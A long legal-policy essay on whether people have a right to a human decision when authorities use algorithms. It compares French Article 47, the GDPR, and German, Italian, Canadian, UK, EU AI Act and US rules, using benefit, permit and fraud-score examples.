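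These are serious objections to prediction, but they apply to people as well as machines. A judge who thinks that young men from a certain estate always reoffend is making the same kind of inference with worse data. The remedy would be to forbid certain grounds for a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The benefit program predicts nothing about the woman, so the objections do not apply to it. They are stronger against the risk scores of the family allowance funds, although a check triggered by a score is much less serious than a prison sentence.

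Respect can also mean letting someone take part in the decision. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales cites Lord Reed's explanation, in a Parole Board case, that fair procedure treats people as responsible agents who should have a chance to participate. The man with the timber house can explain that the wood will weather to grey, or offer to lower the roof by half a metre, and his neighbours can say what they value in the street. An official can change her mind in response, and may permit a slightly different house. The woman who applies for the benefit can add little beyond her payslips, so making her wait for an interview about them would not show respect.

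### The case against a general right

Huq argues that people should not have a general right to a human decision, because none of the four possible grounds he considers justifies one. These grounds are that a human decision might be more accurate across the population, serve a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, avoid a defect in how machines reach decisions, or prevent harm to others.

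Part of his reasoning is that people also take part in machine decisions. They choose the data, define what the system should predict and decide what to do with the result. Human and machine decisions therefore differ mostly in when people take part. An official who reads a file takes part late, after the applicant has told her story, whereas a designer takes part before anyone has applied. On this view, a right to a human decision is a right to have a person involved late, and its supporters have to show why that is better. Their best answers are that an official can consider unusual cases and what the applicant herself contributes, neither of which a designer can know about in advance.

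Huq proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if the predicted event happens to about 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk, and so on for other scores. Huq's right is also meant to deal with privacy, discrimination and fair procedure. He would limit machine decisions to areas with many cases and enough past data to support good predictions, which include welfare and bail but exclude many trials. Even he might hesitate to let a machine decide on the permit, because a planning office handles plenty of applications but may never have had one for a flat-roofed timber house in that street.

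Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two American legal scholars, argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit within existing US administrative law if agencies use it responsibly. American legislators may not delegate power without a guiding principle, and a learning system needs a mathematically precise goal, so an agency has to be unusually clear about what it wants. American courts also weigh the risk of error when they assess whether a procedure is fair, and an accurate system reduces that risk. The argument is persuasive for decisions with a goal that people can state. But the planning office could not write a precise goal for "the character of the neighbourhood" without first settling a question that the law left to be judged house by house.

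The sceptics are also right that human decisions have drawbacks. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning system that was very good at locating defective water pipes, in response to community pressure. Huq reports that the human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Delay is harmful too, and in a benefits office it affects people who are already short of money. As the France Travail example suggested, prejudice can also be harder to find in individual officials than in a program.

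But showing that people are bad at something does not show that a machine is better at it. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises this inference and argues that decisions about people differ from other decisions because they involve emotional and moral considerations. This seems right for the permit. Comparing an income with a ceiling to decide the benefit, however, seems to involve no moral consideration, since Parliament dealt with that when it chose the ceiling.

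Shany (2023) finds that moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support all helped earlier human rights gain recognition. If a right to a human decision has to meet the same standard, it does not need a single justification that covers every case. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) argues that the European version of the right has failed at everything people hoped it would do, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and that the law needs ways to strengthen human agency beyond putting a human in the loop.

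One such way is to give people a right to challenge the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have this right, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the systems themselves. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person looked into the case and found the error. Taylor needed someone to investigate promptly, but she did not need an official to have run the original check.

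Review on request therefore works well for the benefit, provided that refusals are clear and review is easy to request. It still fails people who trust the letter or are too exhausted to object, so the office should also check a sample of uncontested refusals. For the permit, review would come too late, because the neighbours would be contesting a result before any person had considered what they had to say.

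### Could anyone claim a right to AI?

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may give way to calls for decisions by AI if systems keep improving. In 2022, the Conseil d'État considered whether French law would support a claim to a decision by AI. It thought people were unlikely to make such a claim for the time being, because many distrust these systems, and that the claim would be unlikely to succeed.

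French authorities can generally choose how to carry out their duties, so people have no general right to an automated decision. Legal scholars say that public services must adapt to technical change, but the courts have never treated this as giving anyone a right to up-to-date technology. Constitutional objectives such as the proper use of public money bind Parliament, but individuals cannot rely on them directly. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies only to the EU's own institutions. In 2019 the Italian Council of State described automated decisions as a coherent application of the constitutional principle of good administration, but even it did not give anyone a right to them.

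People still have two narrow legal routes when an authority does not automate. A user could ask a court to find that the authority's refusal to automate was a manifest error. The Conseil d'État doubts that this would work unless the service had fallen flagrantly behind the state of the art, given the authority's resources and its users' needs. Someone could also claim compensation for a lost chance, most plausibly in health care, where a statute already entitles patients to the most appropriate treatment. If hospitals commonly used a system that detected a certain tumour, a patient whose hospital did not use it might argue that earlier detection would have given her a better chance.

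The Conseil d'État expects such claims to become stronger as the techniques become ordinary, but would regret it if courts forced authorities to use the techniques. That reluctance seems justified for the benefit as well. A woman who waits ten weeks for a simple comparison of two numbers has a real grievance about the delay, which a right to a decision within ten days would address. The office could then choose between hiring staff and automating the comparison.

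## When does French law let an algorithm decide alone?

An office that wants to automate such a comparison needs legal permission, and most of the conditions are in Article 47 of the data protection act. *Protection des données personnelles Tome 3*, an annotated edition by AFCDP, an association of data protection officers, reproduces the article as the government rewrote it in December 2018. In October 2024 the Defender of Rights still described these conditions as current law.

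Article 47 bans decisions that have legal effects on a person, or significantly affect her, if they are based solely on automated processing of personal data. In 2018, Parliament used an option in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation to add the exception that matters to a benefits office, which lets authorities fully automate individual administrative decisions. The government had argued that people do not always need human intervention to protect their rights, for example when the state calculates their income tax. It also thought the old ban held up mass decisions for which the rules were already precise.

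Article 47 does not limit the exception to bound decisions, and it contains no equivalent of Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity. The Senate's law committee wanted a limit close to this and adopted an amendment by its rapporteur, Joissains (*Amendement n° COM-60*, 2018), that would have allowed full automation only where a program strictly applied rules to established facts. As far as Article 47 is concerned, an authority could automate even its hardship fund, provided it wrote the criteria into the program beforehand and met the other conditions.

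### The data, the letter and the appeal

A program that decides alone may not process sensitive data. Sensitive data includes information that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership. It also includes genetic, biometric and health data, and information about sex life or sexual orientation. If the woman's benefit depended on a disability as well as her income, a program could not grant or refuse it alone, however simple the rule.

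The rule on sensitive data is an odd one for a benefits office. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex, economic vulnerability, place of residence and single parenthood, but none of these counts as sensitive data, so a system may use them and still decide alone. But the EU's Court of Justice has begun to treat data as sensitive even when they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The Defender of Rights warns that this could restrict what authorities may automate, especially in social services, where data on disability are common.

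The letter must state explicitly that the authority used an algorithm to reach the decision. A fully automated decision without this statement is void, though Parliament postponed this penalty until 1 July 2020.

If the woman asks for more, the office must tell her how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to her, and what operations it carried out. For a simple income test, the office can explain in a few lines that the program decided alone, took her income of €1,240 from the tax records and compared it with a ceiling of €1,200. If the office doesn't answer within a month, its silence counts as a refusal under *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017*, and she can take the refusal to Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents. Cada's opinions do not bind the office,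 so she may have to go to court to get the explanation.

Article 47 also requires the authority to control the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to her, in detail and in plain terms, how the system handled her case. If she files an administrative appeal, which asks the office to reconsider, a program may not decide it alone. The law therefore requires an official to review her file only if she appeals.

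### A stricter rule for courts

Courts are subject to a separate, much stricter rule. When a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For administrative decisions, the law prohibits the processing only if it is the *sole* basis. This difference dates from the original act, since the Sénat's first-reading text of 1977 already left "sole" out of the rule for courts.

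Under this wording, a French judge may not base a sentence even partly on the kind of reoffending score that American courts use. The rule does not affect a program that calculates a filing deadline, because the program does not assess anyone's personality. Joissains would have gone further and barred courts from basing any decision on profiling.

### What the Constitutional Council allowed

On 16 May 2018, a group of senators tried to stop the new exception by referring the statute to the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they come into force. The Council set out their objections and its answers in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*.

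The senators argued that an authority which decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They were especially worried about self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. The authority then no longer knows which rules produced a decision, they said, and nobody can guarantee that those rules comply with the law. The constitution gives the Prime Minister the power to make regulations, so an authority that lets an algorithm write its own rules would be abandoning a power of government. Regulations must be public, and an authority cannot publish rules that nobody can determine in advance. The senators also said the provision either had no legal content or was too complex to understand.

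The Council rejected all these objections, but its reasons narrow the exception. It read the statute as letting an authority assess someone's situation by algorithm only under rules and criteria that the authority, as the body responsible for the processing (the "controller"), has defined in advance. The algorithm may apply only the law in force, so the authority hands over no power to make rules.

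The Council then relied on three safeguards: the notice and explanation, the administrative appeal, and the exclusion of sensitive data. It added that a judge can review the decision if someone sues, and may require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

It also inferred from the duty to explain a limit that Article 47 does not state. If an authority cannot disclose how its algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, such as one concerning public security or the detection of offences, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis for any individual decision.

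Finally, the Council held that the authority may not base a decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and validation, because the authority must be able to explain in detail how it handled each case. With these limits, the Council found the safeguards adequate and upheld the provision.

The Council's answer to the first objection is rather thin. The senators had complained that nobody would assess the individual case, and the Council replied that the algorithm would do so by criteria set in advance. But if the authority has to set every criterion in advance, a circumstance that nobody foresaw can be considered only if the person affected appeals.

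### Can a learning system decide alone?

Suppose the benefits office has a system that checks applications for errors and adjusts itself every night based on the errors officials found that day. It clears a file on Monday but would reject an identical one on Thursday, and nobody in the office has checked what changed. The office may not let this system decide alone. It may lawfully use the system only to support an official who looks beyond its output before deciding.

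But the Council's bar does not apply to a self-revising system if the office checks and approves each revision before it takes effect.

A frozen model is harder to classify. Developers train it once on old files, and it then stays the same until someone replaces it. Neither Article 47 nor the Council's decision mentions such models. Read literally, the bar does not cover them, because a frozen model applies the same weights to every applicant and does not revise them. Retraining it produces a new version, which the authority can test before adopting.

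There are two arguments against this reading. The Council assumed that the controller defines the rules in advance, whereas a learning system derives them from data, even if the authority then approves them. More seriously, the Council based the bar on the duty to explain, and freezing a system, such as a neural network with millions of weights, does not make it easier to explain. Forteza (*Amendement n° CL237*, 2018), who proposed the wording on a detailed and intelligible explanation, mentioned deep-learning algorithms in her reasons. This suggests that the duty was aimed at obscure systems as well as changing ones.

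French law is probably best read as letting a frozen model decide alone if the authority has examined its rules, adopted them as its own and can explain each result. A model that adds up points for a dozen known factors could meet this standard. A deep neural network probably could not, because the authority would be approving its test results without knowing its rules.

### When the algorithm only advises

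An authority that keeps an official in the decision must still explain the algorithm. The code on relations between the public and the administration requires the notice and, on request, the four kinds of information for decision support as well as full automation. It applies even if the algorithm uses no personal data, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Public bodies with more than 50 full-time staff must also publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for individual decisions.

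This breadth reflects a political choice. Philippe Le Ray asked the government what had become of the proposal to require real human intervention. In its reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government pointed to the digital statute of 2016 and said that transparency was that statute's guiding principle.

The duties are nevertheless lighter when an algorithm only supports an official's decision. Under Article 47, a missing notice makes a decision void only if the decision was fully automated. A protected secret rules out full automation, but it only shortens the explanation if an official decides. The duty to explain the processing in detail also applies only to full automation. The AI Act gives a right to an explanation in both cases, but only for high-risk systems.

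Compliance is poor as well. Pellissier and Wagener (2025) call the right ineffective in the title of their empirical study, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*. The Defender of Rights reports that, according to some observers, authorities largely ignore the duty to publish the main rules, and notes that they face no penalty for doing so.

Even when an algorithm only advises an official, the authority must disclose on request the weights it applied to the person. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell expects the exact weights in a machine-learning model to remain unclear. Tools for explaining such models give only approximations. The Defender of Rights therefore thinks the Council's limit could extend to partly automated decisions, and wants the government to determine which systems authorities may use for them. If this is right, an authority might be barred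 from using a self-revising system whose workings are unclear, even for advice.

An authority may prefer decision support where the law allows full automation. An official can deal with an unusual case before the decision is sent, and may notice if the system starts refusing everyone after a faulty update. The authority also avoids the risk that a court will declare thousands of decisions void because the letters omitted one required sentence. Even with full automation, it would need staff to handle appeals.

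Because the law imposes lighter duties when an official is involved, an authority with a secret or obscure system also has a less respectable reason to involve one. The official can approve whatever the system recommends, and the authority can call the result decision support. Legally, the algorithm is still deciding alone, but an applicant who receives a signed letter can hardly tell.

### Income tax, school places and the fraud score

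Read strictly, Article 47 would require an official to take part in income tax assessments that involve sensitive data. French taxpayers can claim a credit for trade-union dues and a reduction for certain disabilities, and both claims reveal such data. Otherwise, income tax seems the easiest case for full automation, because people wrote all the rules, the authority can explain any bill from the tax code, and an official can handle disputes. The Defender of Rights uses it as an example of a fully automated decision, and it is the government's own main example. Parliament can hardly have meant to exclude some of these assessments from full automation, but the article makes no exception for them.

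Affelnet helps regional education authorities assign pupils to upper secondary schools. It uses a points scale that takes account of the family's order of preference, the pupil's results and the number of places. People set the scale, so Affelnet does not breach the bar on self-revising algorithms, and the authority can show parents how it calculated their child's score. Article 47 seems to allow full automation unless the scale gives points for something like a medical condition.

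The Education Code gives the decision to the regional director of education, assisted by a committee, so the authority cannot satisfy the code just by running the program. If nobody considers a pupil's file, as the Defender of Rights found in one 2021 case, the decision is fully automated and the authority has to meet all the conditions in Article 47.

The family allowance funds' risk score is the most difficult of the three, because it is unclear whether the score is a decision. Cnaf (2026) describes it as a decision-support algorithm and one of three main ways the funds choose files to check. If that description is accurate, the ban in Article 47 does not apply. But in November 2025 Cnaf's own ethics working group saw a real risk that the score would be reclassified as an automated decision if it proved decisive, even with a person involved. The EU's Court of Justice has already treated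 a credit score as a decision where it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan.

If a court reclassified the score, it might pass more of the tests than its critics would expect. Cada once supported keeping the model then in use secret, which would have ruled out full automation under the Council's decision. This is less of an obstacle now that the current code is public. Receipt of the RSA and single parenthood are not sensitive data. Disability benefits might well have counted as sensitive, but the new model doesn't use them.

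The score also does not seem to revise its own rules, since La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes the 2018 model and its successor as separate versions. In October 2025, Cnaf (2025) was planning to calculate each monthly score from two models until March 2027, giving increasing weight to the one that accounts for pre-filled declarations. A household's score could therefore change even if its circumstances did not, but people at Cnaf would have set the timetable.

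Explaining individual scores would be harder. Cnaf can describe the effect of a single factor. For example, a household that reports a downward discrepancy of €150 in each of at least two quarterly declarations becomes 2.9 times as likely to be among the files the model targets. But this average effect does not explain why the model selected a particular mother. If the score counted as a fully automated decision, the fund would have to give her that explanation on request and notify every household subject to such a decision.

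The case before the Conseil d'État, still pending in February 2026, may not settle whether the score is a decision. In their application, published by ANAS, an association of social workers, the claimants contest Cnaf's refusal to end the scoring rather than a decision about one household. They also allege discrimination, and the judges could annul the refusal on that ground alone.

There has also been some political movement, but none of it changes Article 47. Deputies proposed, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that the funds choose whom to check at random and ignore family situation, income and benefits received, unless information or facts point to fraud. In April 2026 the Defender of Rights published *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), which criticises as approximate the justifications for unequal treatment by targeting algorithms. The report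 also finds that the notices people receive after a check often give insufficient reasons and describe the routes of appeal imprecisely. This weakens the protection Article 47 relies on most, because people who do not understand how to appeal are unlikely to get the human review they are legally entitled to.

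## How do other legal systems draw the line?

French law's conditions for full automation concern the data, the explanation and the appeal. Other legal systems use different criteria, such as how much judgement a decision needs or how much harm it could do. Suppose a man with a chronic back condition applies for a disability benefit. The authority has trained a model on old files, and the model uses his age, work record and medical history to calculate how likely he is to meet the legal threshold of incapacity. If his score is below a cut-off, the system refuses the benefit.

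This is much harder than comparing an income with a ceiling, because nobody wrote the rule that produces the score, the data are about the man's health, and doctors can disagree about whether he meets the threshold.

Most legal systems would at least entitle the man to reasons. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how different countries would treat a restaurant owner who applies online for a pandemic bonus. A page tells her that she does not qualify but not why, and she cannot correct the form or put her case to anyone. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, from the same research project, reports that nearly all the legal systems it covered would treat a refusal without reasons as unlawful. The man could therefore probably overturn a letter that told him only that his score was too low. These systems differ on whether an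 official has to decide his case.

### A ban with exceptions: the EU's data protection regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is worded as a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". But AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it the same way. People therefore do not have to object before it protects them.

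A note on recruitment by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists three exceptions to the ban: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefits authority has no contract with the man, and he can hardly consent freely if he needs the money. In practice the authority needs a law that authorises the decision, the exception France used for its own administration.

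Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a public authority that relies on a law may owe the person affected less than a bank that relies on a contract. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the article guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article requires only "suitable measures" and leaves the legislature to choose them. Using health data requires a further justification, which for a public authority will usually be a law that serves a substantial public interest. France went further and excluded such data from fully automated decisions.

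This design has the advantage that a machine may not decide until a legislature has openly allowed it, even in areas nobody foresaw when the regulation was written. But the protection varies between member states and depends heavily on the words "solely" and "decision". An authority can escape the ban by giving an official a real part in each case, or it can argue that its system does not decide anything. *When is a decision automated?* reports that the British Home Office defended a tool for sorting visa applications by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office gave up the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so the defence was never tested. The Court of Justice's credit-score ruling has since made such a defence harder to use.

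In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply by building its business around it. Her objection is strong for banks and online shops but matters less for a benefits office, because the proposal would leave the exception for decisions authorised by law largely unchanged.

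The proposal is not yet law, and its changes to Article 22 may not survive. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026, and its account of the planned GDPR changes does not mention automated decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament can start only once its members have agreed their own position.

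### A test of discretion: Germany

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is leeway in applying a vague legal term, such as examiners have when they grade a paper, and the courts review its use only lightly.

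German law also protects people whose circumstances do not fit the form. If someone submits a relevant fact that the program cannot process, the authority still has to consider it. For example, if the man with the back condition encloses a letter from his physiotherapist, somebody has to read it. Ferrari Zumbini observes that this rule effectively brings a human being back into the procedure.

Conticelli finds a similar limit in some Spanish regions, including Catalonia and Andalusia, where only decisions without discretion may be fully automated.

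This design comes close to putting Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity into statute, and it is attractive for the same reason. It also fits a wider German caution. Ferrari Zumbini illustrates this with an article in the constitution of Bremen that places human beings above technology and machines.

The main weakness of Section 35a is that a decision without discretion can still be very difficult. German courts recognise a margin of assessment in only a few fields. Elsewhere they fully review how an authority has applied a vague term, because they assume there is one right answer. Whether a man's back condition meets a legal threshold may well be such a question, even if three doctors would answer it differently. Section 35a would then not reserve his case for an official on the ground that it takes judgement, and the decision could be automated if a legal provision allowed it.

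A decision based on fixed criteria can also involve a hidden choice. Conticelli notes that the pandemic bonus looks like a bound decision, but that limited public money may constrain who gets it. If the fund can pay 5,000 restaurants and 8,000 qualify, someone has to decide which 3,000 go without, perhaps by programming the platform to pay whoever applies first. Ferrari Zumbini argues more generally that discretion moves into the design of the system. She would replace the division between bound and discretionary decisions with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions. Her scheme usefully covers decision support, which section 35a does not regulate. But it describes how an authority decides. A legislature would still need a reason, such as discretion or potential harm, to require one kind of decision over another.

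German social benefits come under a looser rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which requires no separate legal provision and does not exclude discretionary decisions. The authority may fully automate a decision as long as nothing in the individual case gives it a reason to involve an official. Tax law contains a similar test, and the electronic tax return has a field where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their case.

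This makes sense for a benefits system with millions of routine files, because the amount of human attention can depend on the case instead of the wording of the statute. But a person, or more likely a program, has to detect the reason a case needs that attention. A disputed diagnosis is an obvious reason, whereas the man's file will look routine if his doctor left out the one finding that mattered.

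### A decision reserved to a person: Italy

Italy's rule arose from a dispute over teaching posts. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers. Some ended up in provinces far from home, even though lower-ranked colleagues got posts they had asked for. Several went to court, and in 2019 their cases reached the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court.

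In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted the use of algorithms but treated the rule inside the program as a legal rule, even though it took a mathematical form. People must therefore be able to know the rule, and judges must be able to review it. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court added three principles drawn from European law. People have a right to know that an authority is using an automated process and to understand its logic. The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, and it must not discriminate.

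The court said the second principle, which Italian lawyers call non-exclusivity, requires a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or contradicting the automated result. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. An Italian authority could use an algorithm for discretionary decisions if a person could still contradict it, whereas a German authority may not fully automate such decisions.

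Parliament then put a similar idea into Law 132/2025. Article 14 encourages authorities to use AI to work faster and better, but only as a tool to support their decisions. In Ferrari Zumbini's translation, the individual with the power to decide "remains solely responsible for any measures and procedures involving artificial intelligence". She concludes that an official should review every output before it becomes final and must be free to override it. Her conclusion goes a little further than the wording, which does not prescribe how the official should use the system.

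Italian law gives the man with the back condition the clearest answer, and makes it harder for an authority to blame the model than any other law considered here. The authority may use the model for advice, but an official has to make the decision, however accurate the model is and however simple the case. The man also knows that a particular person is responsible.

Whether the Italian rule applies depends on the technology. The law borrows its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. An official must therefore decide whether to reject a simple form as incomplete if a machine-learning model checks it. But if a program cuts off someone's care using a points scale written by people, Article 14 probably does not apply, and that person would have to rely on the 2019 case law, which covers algorithms of every kind.

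Following the rule properly also takes a lot of staff time. If an office handles 600 applications a day and its five officials each spend six hours on files, they have three minutes for each case. Such a requirement can also achieve little in practice. Austria's general procedure act requires an authorised person to approve written decisions, but Ferrari Zumbini describes that signature as merely formal, though it does identify someone who is responsible.

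### Tiers of impact: Canada

In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess each system before using it and place it at one of four levels, based on how its decisions could affect people. Level I decisions have little or no impact and are easy to reverse. Level II decisions have moderate impacts that are probably short-lived. Level III decisions have high impacts that can be difficult to reverse and continue over time, and level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible.

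A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and people must also intervene at specific points in the process. Other duties increase with the level. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

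The level comes from a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A refused disability benefit can leave someone without enough money for months, and the model would use sensitive data on a vulnerable group, so the man's case should be rated level III. He would then be entitled to a human decision.

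But a department can take 15 per cent off its risk score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk. Level III begins just above 50 per cent, so if the disability model scores 58 per cent, good documentation, consultation and testing can bring it down to level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. That may be reasonable if the precautions make wrong refusals less likely. It is harder to defend if they mostly produce paperwork, because the man loses just as much money when the model gets his case wrong.

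Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers decision support, which is its great advantage. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid testing a model or explaining a refusal by having an officer sign the decision.

Enforcement is weaker. The directive is an internal government policy, so departments must follow it, but it gives the man no right of his own. Each department also fills in the questionnaire about its own system. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people putting it into practice had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but that nobody had developed one (transcript on openparliament.ca).

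The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft circulated beforehand, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. It added that people at those levels should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them. At the lower levels, people would help check the system's quality and could also override its decisions. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the final amendments improve transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, and its summary does not mention loosening the rule on human decisions.

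### Permission first, human review later: the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it and lifted the general ban on significant decisions made by machine alone. An organisation may now make most of these decisions without human involvement, as long as it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention.

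*What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes human "intervention" from human "involvement". Involvement takes place while an organisation is making a decision, and a decision with meaningful involvement is not fully automated. Intervention comes afterwards, when someone asks a person to review an automated decision, and the reviewer must be able to change the result. British law has thus largely moved human participation from before the decision to after it.

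Review on request suits a bound decision such as the one on the income benefit. But the man with the back condition would go without his money while he waited, and people whose illness makes it hard to work can also struggle to request a review.

He has better protection than most people because his score depends on his health. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* notes that strict limits still apply to automated decisions that use "special category" data, such as health data. Unless he gives explicit consent, a law must require or authorise the decision, and there must be a substantial public interest in processing the data.

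Even this may not keep an official involved in his case. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, and the benefits department could argue that this provision authorises the refusal. Parliament is unlikely to have had machine-learned scores in mind in 1998, but the wording does not exclude them. If the argument succeeded and the department also showed the required public interest, it could refuse him on the score alone, and he would have to ask for a person to consider his case afterwards.

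Ministers can also move the line without a new Act, by making regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, provided both houses of Parliament approve them. This lets the law keep up with technology, but it also gives the government, which runs many of the systems, a say in when the safeguards apply to it. More clarity would help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

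In Britain, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, advises that many decisions outside the special rules will still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. Ferrari Zumbini adds that the common law requires enough human oversight to keep important decisions fair. For mass decisions, an authority can provide this oversight by checking samples, controlling quality or offering a human appeal, without checking every file.

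### The EU AI Act requires oversight, not a human decision

The EU's AI Act regulates systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions. The Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, so the disability score would count as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires the system's developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to disregard its results and stop it, as in the draft Act. Article 26 requires the public authority using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

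Neither article requires anyone to decide the man's application. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes taking part in a decision from overseeing it by what happens if the person does nothing. A person who takes part is a "gate", since no decision comes out without her. An overseer is a "switch" who can stop or change the decisions the system produces without her.

An office could handle the refusals that the disability model prepares each day in two ways. It could require an official to approve each one before it goes out, or it could send them all at midnight unless she stops them. On a busy day, she may spend equally long looking at the screen either way. But if she is off sick, the refusals go out only under the second arrangement.

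Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between these two arrangements, but they point out that a well-known scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much they do without people, places them only one step apart. The difference also matters legally. The second office might satisfy Article 14 with a well-trained overseer who has time to intervene, but a refusal she never opened would still be a fully automated decision, which Article 22 would forbid unless a law allowed it.

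Oversight can also take place before or after an individual decision. Someone may study last week's refusals and adjust the cut-off, or decide in advance that the model may never refuse a person with a degenerative disease. Both measures could protect far more applicants than one careful official can, so an authority may want someone to oversee the system as well as someone to decide individual cases. If the same official does both jobs, she has to oversee a process that includes her own decisions, which Baum and Laux regard as a problem that the system's design has to solve.

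The Act comes close to requiring a human decision in one situation. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another biometric feature, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Regulating the system has clear advantages. Correcting a faulty model is more efficient than hoping that each official notices its mistakes, and the duties still apply when the authority uses the system only for decision support. However, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that human oversight can fail to protect people, or even make things worse for them, if the law neglects the quality of that oversight. Officials can also misuse the power to intervene. In 2022, as Ferrari Zumbini recounts, local authorities in the Chinese province of Henan overrode a Covid-tracking system to give hundreds of people a red code,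 which stopped them from travelling to a protest over a financial scandal.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that changes to the AI Act had entered into force, moving the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for one group of systems, mainly AI built into regulated products. The EU had split these changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus so that it could move the deadline in time (Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, 2026), and adopted them on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

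The later start covers Articles 14 and 26 and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public bodies will have to carry out. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on practices such as social scoring, which took effect in February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. For high-risk systems already in use before the new start date, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design. An authority that started using a disability score today could therefore run it for several years before the Act required anyone to oversee it. Article 22 applies throughout, and Ropes & Gray stress that complying with one of the two laws does not automatically satisfy the other.

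### The American federal rule

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A score that determines access to a disability benefit would almost certainly qualify. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. People must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

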